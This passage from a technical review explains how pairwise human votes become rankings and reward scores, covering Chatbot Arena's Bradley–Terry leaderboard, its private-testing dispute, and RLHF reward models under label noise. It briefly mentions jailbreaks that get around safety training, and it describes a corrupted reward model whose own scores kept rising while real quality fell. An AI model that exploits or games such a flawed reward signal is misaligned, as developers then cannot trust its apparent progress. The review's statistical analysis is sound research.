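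The circular design probably exaggerates the loss. With 80 pairs there are 16 groups, so arguments on opposite sides of the circle are linked only by a chain of eight comparisons, and errors accumulate along the chain. The same number of random pairs would usually link these arguments in fewer steps.

*Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports a similar thinning test on statements from 12 websites' terms and conditions. Bradley–Terry rankings from at least half of the human comparisons were similar to those from the full set. Both this study and that of Gienapp and colleagues compared the thinned rankings with the same model's fit to all the votes. Neither tested counting, so their results show how stable the Bradley–Terry rankings were but not whether counting would have been worse.

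### Later tests of GPPL

Miller, Do Dinh and colleagues (2020) entered GPPL in a Spanish humour competition with 24,000 training tweets and 6,000 test tweets, where it did poorly (*Predicting the Humorousness of Tweets Using Gaussian Process Preference Learning*). One task was to predict each funny tweet's average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. GPPL's root mean squared error was 1.81 points, against 0.74 for the winner and 2.46 for a baseline that gave every tweet a 3. The other task was to tell humorous tweets from the rest. GPPL scored 0.660 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.821 for the winner.

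The data did not suit the method because annotators had rated the tweets instead of comparing them. Miller and colleagues made artificial pairs in which the tweet with the higher average rating always won. A two-point gap and a tenth-of-a-point gap could therefore produce the same label, and the pairs had none of the reversals that a Thurstone model uses to estimate distances. The researchers then had to train a second model to convert the scores back to the rating scale. They blame much of the poor result on these conversions.

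GPPL's ranking may have been better than its rating errors suggest. On test data from the previous year's contest, which the researchers used for development, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, close to the 0.56 for new English jokes. GPPL achieved this with word embeddings trained on tweets. When the embeddings came from Wikipedia, news and web pages, the correlation fell almost to zero, so a prior based on similarity is useful only if the features capture what matters to annotators.

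In *Ranking Creative Language Characteristics in Small Data Scenarios*, Siekiera, Köppel and colleagues (2020) applied a neural network called DirectRanker to the original jokes and metaphors. It passes two texts through identical networks and uses the difference between the outputs to predict which text should rank higher. Like the neural reward models discussed later, it learns which features matter. They also combined its scores with GPPL's in a weighted sum, fitting the weights on texts held out from training. The table gives each method's rank correlation on new texts, averaged over four fits, with word embeddings as input.

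| Share of texts used for training | 60% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes: GPPL | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Jokes: DirectRanker | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Jokes: combined | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Metaphors: GPPL | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Metaphors: DirectRanker | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Metaphors: combined | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Using 10% of the texts leaves about 1% of the pairs, or about 280 pairs for 400 jokes. GPPL was better for the jokes and DirectRanker for the metaphors. With the same features, combining the two methods added at most 0.04 to the better one's result. Siekiera and colleagues report larger gains, averaging 14% for jokes and 16% for metaphors, but those are relative to the earlier version of GPPL.

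The comparison also favors DirectRanker. Siekiera and colleagues computed counting scores from the training votes, used them to label every possible pair of training texts, and trained DirectRanker on those labels. The reference ranking came from counting too, so DirectRanker learned to imitate the rule that produced the reference, while GPPL learned from the votes themselves.

GPPL treats every disagreement between annotators as noise. The 2019 paper by Simpson and Gurevych adds personal taste by giving person j a score for text x of

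t(x) + Σ v꜀(x)w꜀(j)

Here t is the consensus, each v꜀ is a pattern of preferences that some people share, and w꜀(j) is how strongly person j follows it. Both t and the patterns have Gaussian process priors, so similar texts again get similar scores. Simpson and Gurevych tested the model on arguments that 1,442 people had compared, with only about 11 pairs per person. Modeling individual tastes improved its predictions of the consensus, which suggests that the disagreement was not all random error.

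## Leaderboards of language models built from user votes

The joke dataset had thousands of texts with a few dozen votes each. Public leaderboards of language models have far fewer items and thousands of votes on each, but the votes are unevenly spread and come from anonymous visitors. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in 2023. It has since become a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

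### From votes to scores

A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers, A and B, from unnamed models that the site picks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence it. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast 243,000 votes on 50 models by January 2024. An even spread would have given each of the 1,225 pairs about 200 votes, but the site paired models of similar performance more often because those results were the least certain.

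At first the site used Elo, which adjusts the ratings after every vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains the switch to a Bradley–Terry fit that December. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players, whose strength changes. Most language models are fixed versions, and LMSYS had every past vote, so the order of the votes should not affect the ratings, but under Elo it affected them considerably. LMSYS had already steadied the ratings by running Elo on 1,000 random orders of the votes, but the confidence intervals from those runs were too wide. The two methods gave almost the same ranking, so the main gain from switching was a better measure of uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that Elo scores never converge to the true scores, even if true scores exist, while Bradley–Terry scores fitted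 to all the votes do.

The fit counts a tie as half a win for each model. The site kept Elo's units, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead only 51%.

### Raw win rates against fitted scores

The scores that LMSYS published in December 2023 show how much a ranking by raw win rate can differ from the fitted ranking. Claude 2.1 had 1118 points and Vicuna-33B had 1093. The table gives the win rates that the published scores imply against three sets of opponents.

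| Opponents | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 other listed models, equally often | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4-0613, equally often | 41% | 37% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta and PPLX-7B-Online, equally often | 62% | 59% |

Claude 2.1's win rate is three or four percentage points higher than Vicuna-33B's whenever the two models face the same opponents. But either model's win rate varies by about 22 points depending on its opponents. If Claude 2.1 mostly faced the GPT-4 models and Vicuna-33B mostly faced the weak models, Vicuna-33B would have a much higher raw win rate.

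Real pairings are less extreme, but two features of the site have a similar effect. It pairs similar models, so weak models face weak opponents. Models also come and go, so an old model may have won its votes against a weaker field. LMSYS ran into this with two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version left the site in June, when OpenAI's service switched to a newer one, yet its fitted rating was later 1201, compared with about 1152 for its successor. LMSYS suggested three explanations: the visitors had changed, the old version had never been compared with the models added after July, or people really did prefer it. LMSYS put the old version back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still winning often.

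*MedArena* (2026), a similar comparison in which clinicians vote, computes win rates, Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry scores. It describes the Bradley–Terry fit as more robust than Elo when pairings are uneven.

### Making the design balanced afterwards

Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair of models, so a pair with 50 votes counts as much as one with 1,000. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an improved version of this weighting in July 2025.

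The weights restore the balanced design by making every pair of models count equally. As long as every pair has some votes, averaging each model's win rates against its opponents therefore gives the same order as the fit. The choice between counting and maximum likelihood affects the ranking only when some pairs never met, because only the fitted model can estimate win rates for those pairs.

Weighting can let a few votes on a rare pair move the scores a lot, and Arena reports wider confidence intervals and more ties as a result. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy in late 2026, also claims that the weights keep the scores unbiased however the site samples the models. That cannot be true for pairs with no chance of being compared, such as a retired model and one that arrived later. Weights cannot replace the missing votes, so the relative position of these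 models depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Intervals, style and suspicious votes

The usual standard errors assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true. Chiang and colleagues preferred "sandwich" errors, which also use the observed scatter of the votes and remain valid in large samples even if the model is wrong. The resulting interval is for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score, which may not describe anyone's preferences. According to the changelog, the live site instead bootstrapped its intervals, by refitting the model to many random resamples of the votes, until July 2025. It then adopted a closed formula that gave nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

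Arena now shows each model's rank by score and its rank spread, the best and worst ranks consistent with the score intervals. If three models have intervals of 1490–1510, 1485–1505 and 1460–1480, the first two each have a spread of 1 to 2, and the third has a spread of 3 to 3.

Voters may also reward an answer for its looks. In 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which adjusts for length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The fit gains one term for each feature:

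P(i beats j) = logistic(sᵢ − sⱼ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄)

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and the fit estimates the β's along with the scores. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.30 of it. The remaining gap is 0.11, so A would win about 53% of the time if the answers were equally long. This adjustment assumes that length is only a matter of style. If A's answers are longer because they are more complete, style control removes some real quality.

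In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left, and that models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. It now corrects for these biases the same way, by including a term for each in the fit.

Before fitting, Arena also discards votes on extra copies of the most common prompts (about 10% of votes), votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name (under 4%) and, since September 2025, all votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues had proposed a test for such patterns, which compares each of a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models. Like other methods that screen people by how well they agree with others, it might also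 exclude careful people with unusual tastes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination of votes is impossible, so they used a formula that approximates each vote's effect on the gap between two models. They deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ranking model to confirm the change.

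On a published set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes was enough to change which model ranked first. GPT-4-1106-preview narrowly led GPT-4-0125-preview, and the deleted votes were losses by the second-placed model to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both ranked far lower. (The paper is inconsistent about which version led, but only this order fits the deleted votes.) Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote's effect grows with the difference between the result and the predicted probability.

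| Dataset | Judges | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
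| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

A lead that can be reversed by deleting two votes was already a statistical tie. Suppose two models have 5,000 votes each and the average vote carries p(1 − p) = 0.2 of information. The standard error of the gap between their scores is then about 8 points, while deleting two big upsets moves the gap by about 0.3 points. Even a lead of two standard errors would disappear after about 100 well-chosen deletions, or 0.17% of the dataset. Raw win rates would be fragile in much the same way, so the result is not a reason to prefer counting.

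When Huang and colleagues ranked models by whether their confidence intervals overlapped, they had to delete 29 votes instead of two to change the top group. When they deleted 1% of the votes at random, the top model on Chatbot Arena stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, while the top model in every other dataset stayed the same in every trial.

They attribute MT-bench's robustness to its expert judges and its 80 carefully written questions. Another likely reason is that it has only six models. The average model there takes part in a third of all votes, compared with 4% when there are 50 models, so deleting a given fraction of one model's votes removes a much larger share of the dataset. Wider gaps at the top also make a ranking more robust. With all the second-placed model's votes removed from Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took 38 deletions, and with the second to fifth models removed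 it took 63, still only about 0.1% of the votes.

### The dispute over private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the site of favoring large companies. The researchers examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Developers could test private variants, publish the best score and drop the rest, and Meta had tested 27 variants this way before releasing Llama 4. A single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 models, although its official list of retired models had 47. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the people who run the leaderboard wrote the reply.

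Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, but Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagreed about how much. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place, and at about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

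LMArena's figure is about right if the variants' scores differ only because of noise. With 3,000 votes on even matches, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, which would have to come mostly from real differences between them. In that case, voters do prefer the chosen variant. The remaining objection is that some developers got more attempts than others, or tuned a model to please these particular voters, and collecting more votes would not fix either problem.

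In one example of tuning, Meta customized the version of Llama 4 on LMArena's site for human preference. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made this clearer.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped. With standard errors of about 11 points, the scores of two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. The experiment still shows that two models can be equally good even when four others rank between them.

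Part of the dispute was over which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

Unequal sampling does not by itself bias a correct Bradley–Terry fit, but it gives the models sampled more often narrower intervals and their developers more prompts to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% raised its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain could differ with human voters.

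LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer could test privately. It promised clearer records of retired models. Under the policy of late 2026, developers may still test several variants privately, but a model tested this way keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes after release. Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments.

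### No true score to check against

With this many votes, researchers can measure how stable a ranking is and how it responds to changes in design, but not whether it is accurate, because nobody knows a language model's true score. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is evidence against random clicking. However, experts and visitors could both favor confident or well-formatted answers.

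The quantity that the score estimates also changes with who votes, what they ask and which models are in the pool. The chats that Arena began to count in May 2026 have longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added them. A model's score could rise or fall this way even if the model had not changed, and neither the old score nor the new one would be wrong.

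Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also ranked models with AutoEvals, a method that replaces the voters with reward models based on millions of these votes.

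## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Arena collects thousands of votes on each language model. The comparisons that developers use to train those models cover many thousands of texts, often with only one vote on each. Counting would be almost useless on such sparse data, and maximum likelihood works only because the reward model computes its scores from the texts.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

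Training starts from a base policy, a language model that already gives reasonable answers. ("Policy" means the probabilities a model assigns to the possible responses to a prompt.) The base policy produces two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers train the reward model on many such choices. They usually take a copy of a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the base policy to give high-scoring responses more often.

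The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as a maximum likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison adds this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here σ is the logistic function, x is the prompt, y₊ and y₋ are the chosen and rejected responses, and r is the score. The loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice, so minimizing the total loss maximizes the probability of the observed choices. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, with the strongest effect where the chosen response scores furthest below the rejected one. This loss is still standard, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* used it in October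 2026.

As in any Bradley–Terry fit, the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and here people compare only responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the zero point of the scores is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, so the data can't show whether a good answer about tax law is better than a good poem. This doesn't affect tuning, which only shifts probability between responses to the same prompt.

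### One comparison per response

In typical reward-model data, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Arena, which by then had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. With 80,000 responses, each response would need about 11 random opponents just to make the comparison graph connected, but each has only one.

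The graph instead consists of 40,000 separate pairs. Counting gives half the responses a score of 1 and the other half −1. Maximum likelihood with a free score for each response does no better, because it places the two responses in each pair infinitely far apart and cannot compare responses from different pairs.

Shared text features connect pairs from different prompts. Suppose that in 100 pairs, each for a different prompt, one response cites a source and the other does not, and people choose the one with the source 70 times. If the score depends only on this feature, the maximum likelihood estimate of the value of citing a source is log(7/3), or about 0.85. This estimate is finite and applies to responses that nobody has compared. A reward model learns many such regularities at once, including ones that no developer has named.

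When scores are computed from features of the responses, accuracy depends on the complexity of the function to be learned, not on the number of responses. For scores that are weighted sums of d fixed features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the error after n comparisons is at most on the order of √(d/n). With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, this is 0.1, before a constant factor. The bound applies to error in the feature directions that the comparisons cover, so it guarantees little about unfamiliar kinds of response. Sun and colleagues proved convergence for networks that take fixed text embeddings as input, provided that the true scores vary smoothly with the embeddings and that few of the compared pairs have a near-certain winner.

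Because reward models must generalize, the simulations without features also give only limited evidence about training data. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, which compared Borda counts with Bradley–Terry fits, presents its methods as ways to assemble better comparisons for a reward model, not as replacements for the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Why the size of a gap matters

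A leaderboard mainly needs the right order, but tuning also uses the distances between scores. Developers usually maximize

average score − (1/β) × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned policy π has moved from the base policy, and β sets how much the scores count relative to that movement. At the maximum, no small shift of probability between responses can bring a gain, so r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π_base(y)) must be the same for every response y. Solving for π gives the formula that Halpern and colleagues use:

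π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × exp(βr(y))

Suppose response A's true score is 2 above B's. At β = 1, tuning should multiply the odds of A over B by exp(2), or 7.4. If the reward model overstates the gap as 3, the factor becomes exp(3), or 20.1. If the base policy produced only these two responses, equally often, the tuned policy would produce A 95% of the time instead of 88%.

A larger β magnifies small errors. A gap of 0.1 in score changes the odds by 11% at β = 1 and multiplies them by 148 at β = 50. Without the KL penalty, the higher-scored option wins however small the gap, as in Kim and colleagues' example of two almost equal groups.

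An error that stretches every gap by the same factor is fairly harmless, because dividing β by that factor restores the intended policy. Uneven errors are worse because no single value of β can correct them. Careless answers, for example, shrink large gaps more than small ones.

The formula also shows how disagreement between people affects the tuned model. If 55% of people prefer A to B and the reward model matches that share, the score gap is log(55/45), or 0.20. If the base policy gives only A and B, equally often, the tuned policy gives A 55% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 10. A developer who raises β to get better answers on questions with a clear best response also shifts the model's answers on contested questions towards the majority's choice.

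### What keeps the gaps finite

A single comparison can make an estimated score gap infinite even when the rest of the data are plentiful. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. C has a 0.27 probability of winning its only comparison, and if it wins, maximum likelihood places it infinitely far above A. A policy tuned on these estimates without a KL penalty would then always give C.

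Shared features prevent many extreme scores in practice, since a network cannot easily give one response an extreme score without changing the scores of similar ones. Large networks can still memorize individual labels, so developers often train on the data only once. In 2022, OpenAI found in its work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, that a reward model's loss on new comparisons could rise after the first pass.

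Stopping training early brings the estimate closer to counting. Zhu and colleagues prove that if each response has its own freely adjustable score and all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent makes every score proportional to wins minus losses. In the example, A would typically have about 731 wins and 269 losses against B, so even after losing to C, its net total is about 461, far above C's 1. Unlike the counting score, this method doesn't divide by the number of comparisons, so a response with few votes stays near zero. A very narrow prior has the same effect.

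Iterative data smoothing instead softens the labels during training. After each pass, it replaces each label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's predicted probability. In the experiments with neural networks, the prediction had a weight of 0.7, so a label of 1 became 0.72 if the prediction was 0.6. Zhu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, after relabeling it with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss of the smoothed ones kept falling. When the researchers tuned policies against the reward models, the true score began to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary models but kept rising with the smoothed ones.

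The "true" scores came from the larger reward model, so every label error was the random kind that the Bradley–Terry model describes. Smoothing also has to be stopped at some point, because in the simplified equations that Zhu and colleagues analyze, the updates reach equilibrium only where the score gap is zero and the label is one half.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score. In their 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which the policy that follows the maximum likelihood scores loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. With the penalty, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They suggest that keeping the tuned policy close to the base policy has a similar effect in practice, because it then stays near the kinds of response that people have compared.

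### Rankings and best–worst pairs

InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses to each prompt. OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and trained the reward model on them, so a ranking of four gave six pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

The Plackett–Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all K responses with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is a response's score, then picks the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the probability of the correct ranking is 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486. Multiplying the three pairwise Bradley–Terry probabilities gives 0.471 instead, because independent comparisons would form a cycle about 13% of the time.

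Zhu and colleagues proved that estimates from both ways of using the rankings converge to the true scores, but that the full Plackett–Luce likelihood gives estimates with a smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had a smaller error, and its advantage was greater for K = 9 than for K = 4. The simulated rankings followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly. If people rank differently, for example by picking the worst response early, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

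Counting becomes useful again when every pair of responses to a prompt has been compared. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains language models to handle private information appropriately. For each prompt, it compares every pair among K new responses on a scale from −2 to 2, and each response's reward is its average margin over the other K − 1. This reward is a counting score that uses margins in a balanced design. People cannot judge each new response during training, so the comparisons come either from a language model that is given human annotations for the same prompt or from a reward model trained on such annotations.

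Developers can also sample several responses and keep only the best and the worst as a training pair. The next table shows why this can help, using ten responses whose true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and that one feature determines quality. The last column gives the approximate amount of information a vote provides about that feature's weight, relative to a vote on a random pair.

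| Pair taken from the ten | Average score gap | Correct labels | Relative information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two in the middle | 0.25 | 56% | 0.15 |
| Two at random | 1.13 | 67% | 1 |
| The best and the worst | 3.08 | 94% | 1.8 |

Sun and colleagues tested the first and third rows by scoring ten responses per prompt with an existing reward model. Training on the two middle responses often failed to produce a useful reward model, while training on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones worked well. But selecting extreme pairs requires a good scorer before anyone has voted. If the scorer is noisy, the responses it puts at the extremes are there partly by luck, so the true gap between them is smaller than the gap in their scores. As with the metaphors, keeping only the extremes also discards evidence about ordinary responses.

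### Whether order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model does not need the Bradley–Terry loss, because tuning only needs scores in the right order, which a simpler method can provide. The method labels each text in a comparison as a win or a loss and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the text. A text's score is its predicted log-odds of winning. Because the classifier never sees the opposing text, this is close to counting wins with shared features.

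Ignoring which opponents a response was compared with causes little trouble here, because both responses to a prompt come from the same model and so have the same pool of opponents. It would cause trouble if the responses came from both strong and weak models and some were compared mostly with responses from strong models.

The researchers ran more than 12,000 experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with six base models, including versions of Gemma and Llama 3. Existing reward models labeled the comparisons in place of human annotators, with error rates from 5% to 38%. To test each new reward model, the researchers generated 500 responses per prompt, picked the one it scored highest, and evaluated that response with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry networks, and their performance fell less as errors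 increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. When the noise was fixed and the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000, the classifiers did better throughout.

This test supports the argument only for picking the best of several responses, which depends just on the order of their scores. A policy proportional to exp(βr) also depends on the differences between scores, but the classifier's differences can still be roughly right. If opponents' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a response 2 points above the average opponent has log-odds of winning of about 1.7 rather than 2. This is mostly a change of scale, which adjusting β can correct.

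Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. This raised performance substantially, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score and are therefore labelled more accurately. It is unclear how well this would work with people, who would have to decide whether an explanation of Venus is better than a cookie recipe without the scores that the simulated annotators had for every response. Those scores may not be comparable across prompts if the annotating model learned only from comparisons within prompts, since adding a constant to every score for one prompt would fit such data equally well.

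### Wrong labels

Human labels may have a much higher error rate than the range in which Bradley–Terry did best. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 125,334 of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF (39%) are noise. Nobody has an independent record of the right answers, so some of these labels may reflect real differences of opinion rather than errors. The paper also notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so errors are not spread evenly.

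Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two Bradley–Terry reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped.

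A calibrated fit should produce smaller gaps, as with careless answers. At DeBERTa's halfway point, a 95% preference becomes 80%, and its score gap falls from 2.94 to 1.41. The order of the two responses stays the same, so accuracy hardly changes. Because β can offset a general loss of scale, the halved gaps alone do not show that a tuned model would be worse.

In a second, more direct test of the harm, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each damaged reward model to pick one, and scored the pick with the undamaged model. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were swapped and vanished at 50%. Yet even the scores from the model trained on 50% swapped labels kept rising for its own picks as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. That model's scores also correlated more strongly with response length,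 at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for the undamaged model.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The test on close pairs was harsh because it reversed every label, whereas people who found those pairs difficult would still get about half of them right.

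Wu also reports an experiment in which fifty people picked the better of two AI responses and then had to justify the pick. On some questions, the next page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice in 91% of 200 cases. This casts doubt on written justifications more than on the labels, since an ordinary project would already have recorded the original choice.

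Random labels do less damage than swapped ones, because half of them are right by chance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and replaced some of them with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, was 84% with the original labels, 76% with half of them random and 53% with all of them random. Guessing would give 50%.

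Several methods try to repair or avoid bad labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a trained model disagreed with (25% of all labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries), and language models improved more when trained on the altered labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* weights training examples differently and reports gains on human preference data in several settings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of a pool of 16 million, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Curation combined human checks with automatic filtering, so its success also depends on how well the filter works. Like the reliability models described earlier, these methods can remove unusual opinions along with mistakes.

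### One vote each, or several

One vote on each of many pairs is a better use of a fixed budget than several votes on fewer pairs. Pairs have peculiarities that a reward model's features miss, and repeated votes on the same pair do not average these out. Similarly, in counting, repeated votes do not average out the luck of which items each item was compared with. If the features captured everything that people care about, the two plans would give similar information, as long as the pairs covered the same range of texts. The results from the thinned joke votes also favored spreading votes over more pairs.

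Direct tests on reward models are scarce, but there is a related experiment on search engines. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) held the total number of relevance labels fixed and spread them over all, half, a third or a quarter of the queries. Search results were best with one label on every query and worsened as the labels were concentrated on fewer queries. However, the extra labels came from a language model and marked additional relevant passages, rather than being repeated votes on the same passage.

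Turning several votes into a majority label wastes more information. When a pair is close to even, the probability that a majority of three favours the higher-scoring item is about 1.5 times as far from 50% as it is for a single vote. The information a label gives about the score gap grows with the square of that distance, so this majority label is worth about 2.25 single votes, although it uses three. A majority of five is worth about 3.5. Keeping the vote share avoids this loss. If three of five people prefer A, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is log(3/2), or 0.41, while a majority label would push it towards infinity.

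Repeated votes are still useful for identifying careless annotators and pairs that people disagree on. *PrivacyAlign* typically used more annotators per prompt for testing than for training. Test prompts had 3 to 5 annotators each, while training prompts had 2 to 6, with a median of two.

Choosing pairs well can also yield more information from the same number of annotations. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tested D-optimal designs, which select the pairs that most reduce the joint uncertainty about a model's weights. These designs did better than other selection methods for batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons. The paper recommends small batches with frequent retraining, because retraining its small network on 10,000 annotations took only minutes.

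### Scores that allow for disagreement

A Bradley–Terry reward model can represent a split vote only as a small gap, so it gives two mediocre responses and two divisive ones the same scores if their vote shares match. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning in the 2024 paper that restated the Borda result for language models. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A developer can tune a language model to maximize a low percentile of this distribution, which penalizes responses that some people strongly dislike. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) lists this work among methods that make reward models more robust to noise or to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

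The simplest version gives response i a mean score rᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ:

P(i beats j) = Φ((rᵢ − rⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²))

This is Thurstone's model with noise that can differ from item to item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the scores, because the model no longer fixes the size of the noise.

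They resolve this with two anchors, which are labels for whether a response is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose a response has an 84% chance of scoring above a low threshold of −1 and a 50% chance of scoring above a high threshold of 1. Its mean score is then 1, and since −1 is one standard deviation below the mean, the standard deviation is 2.

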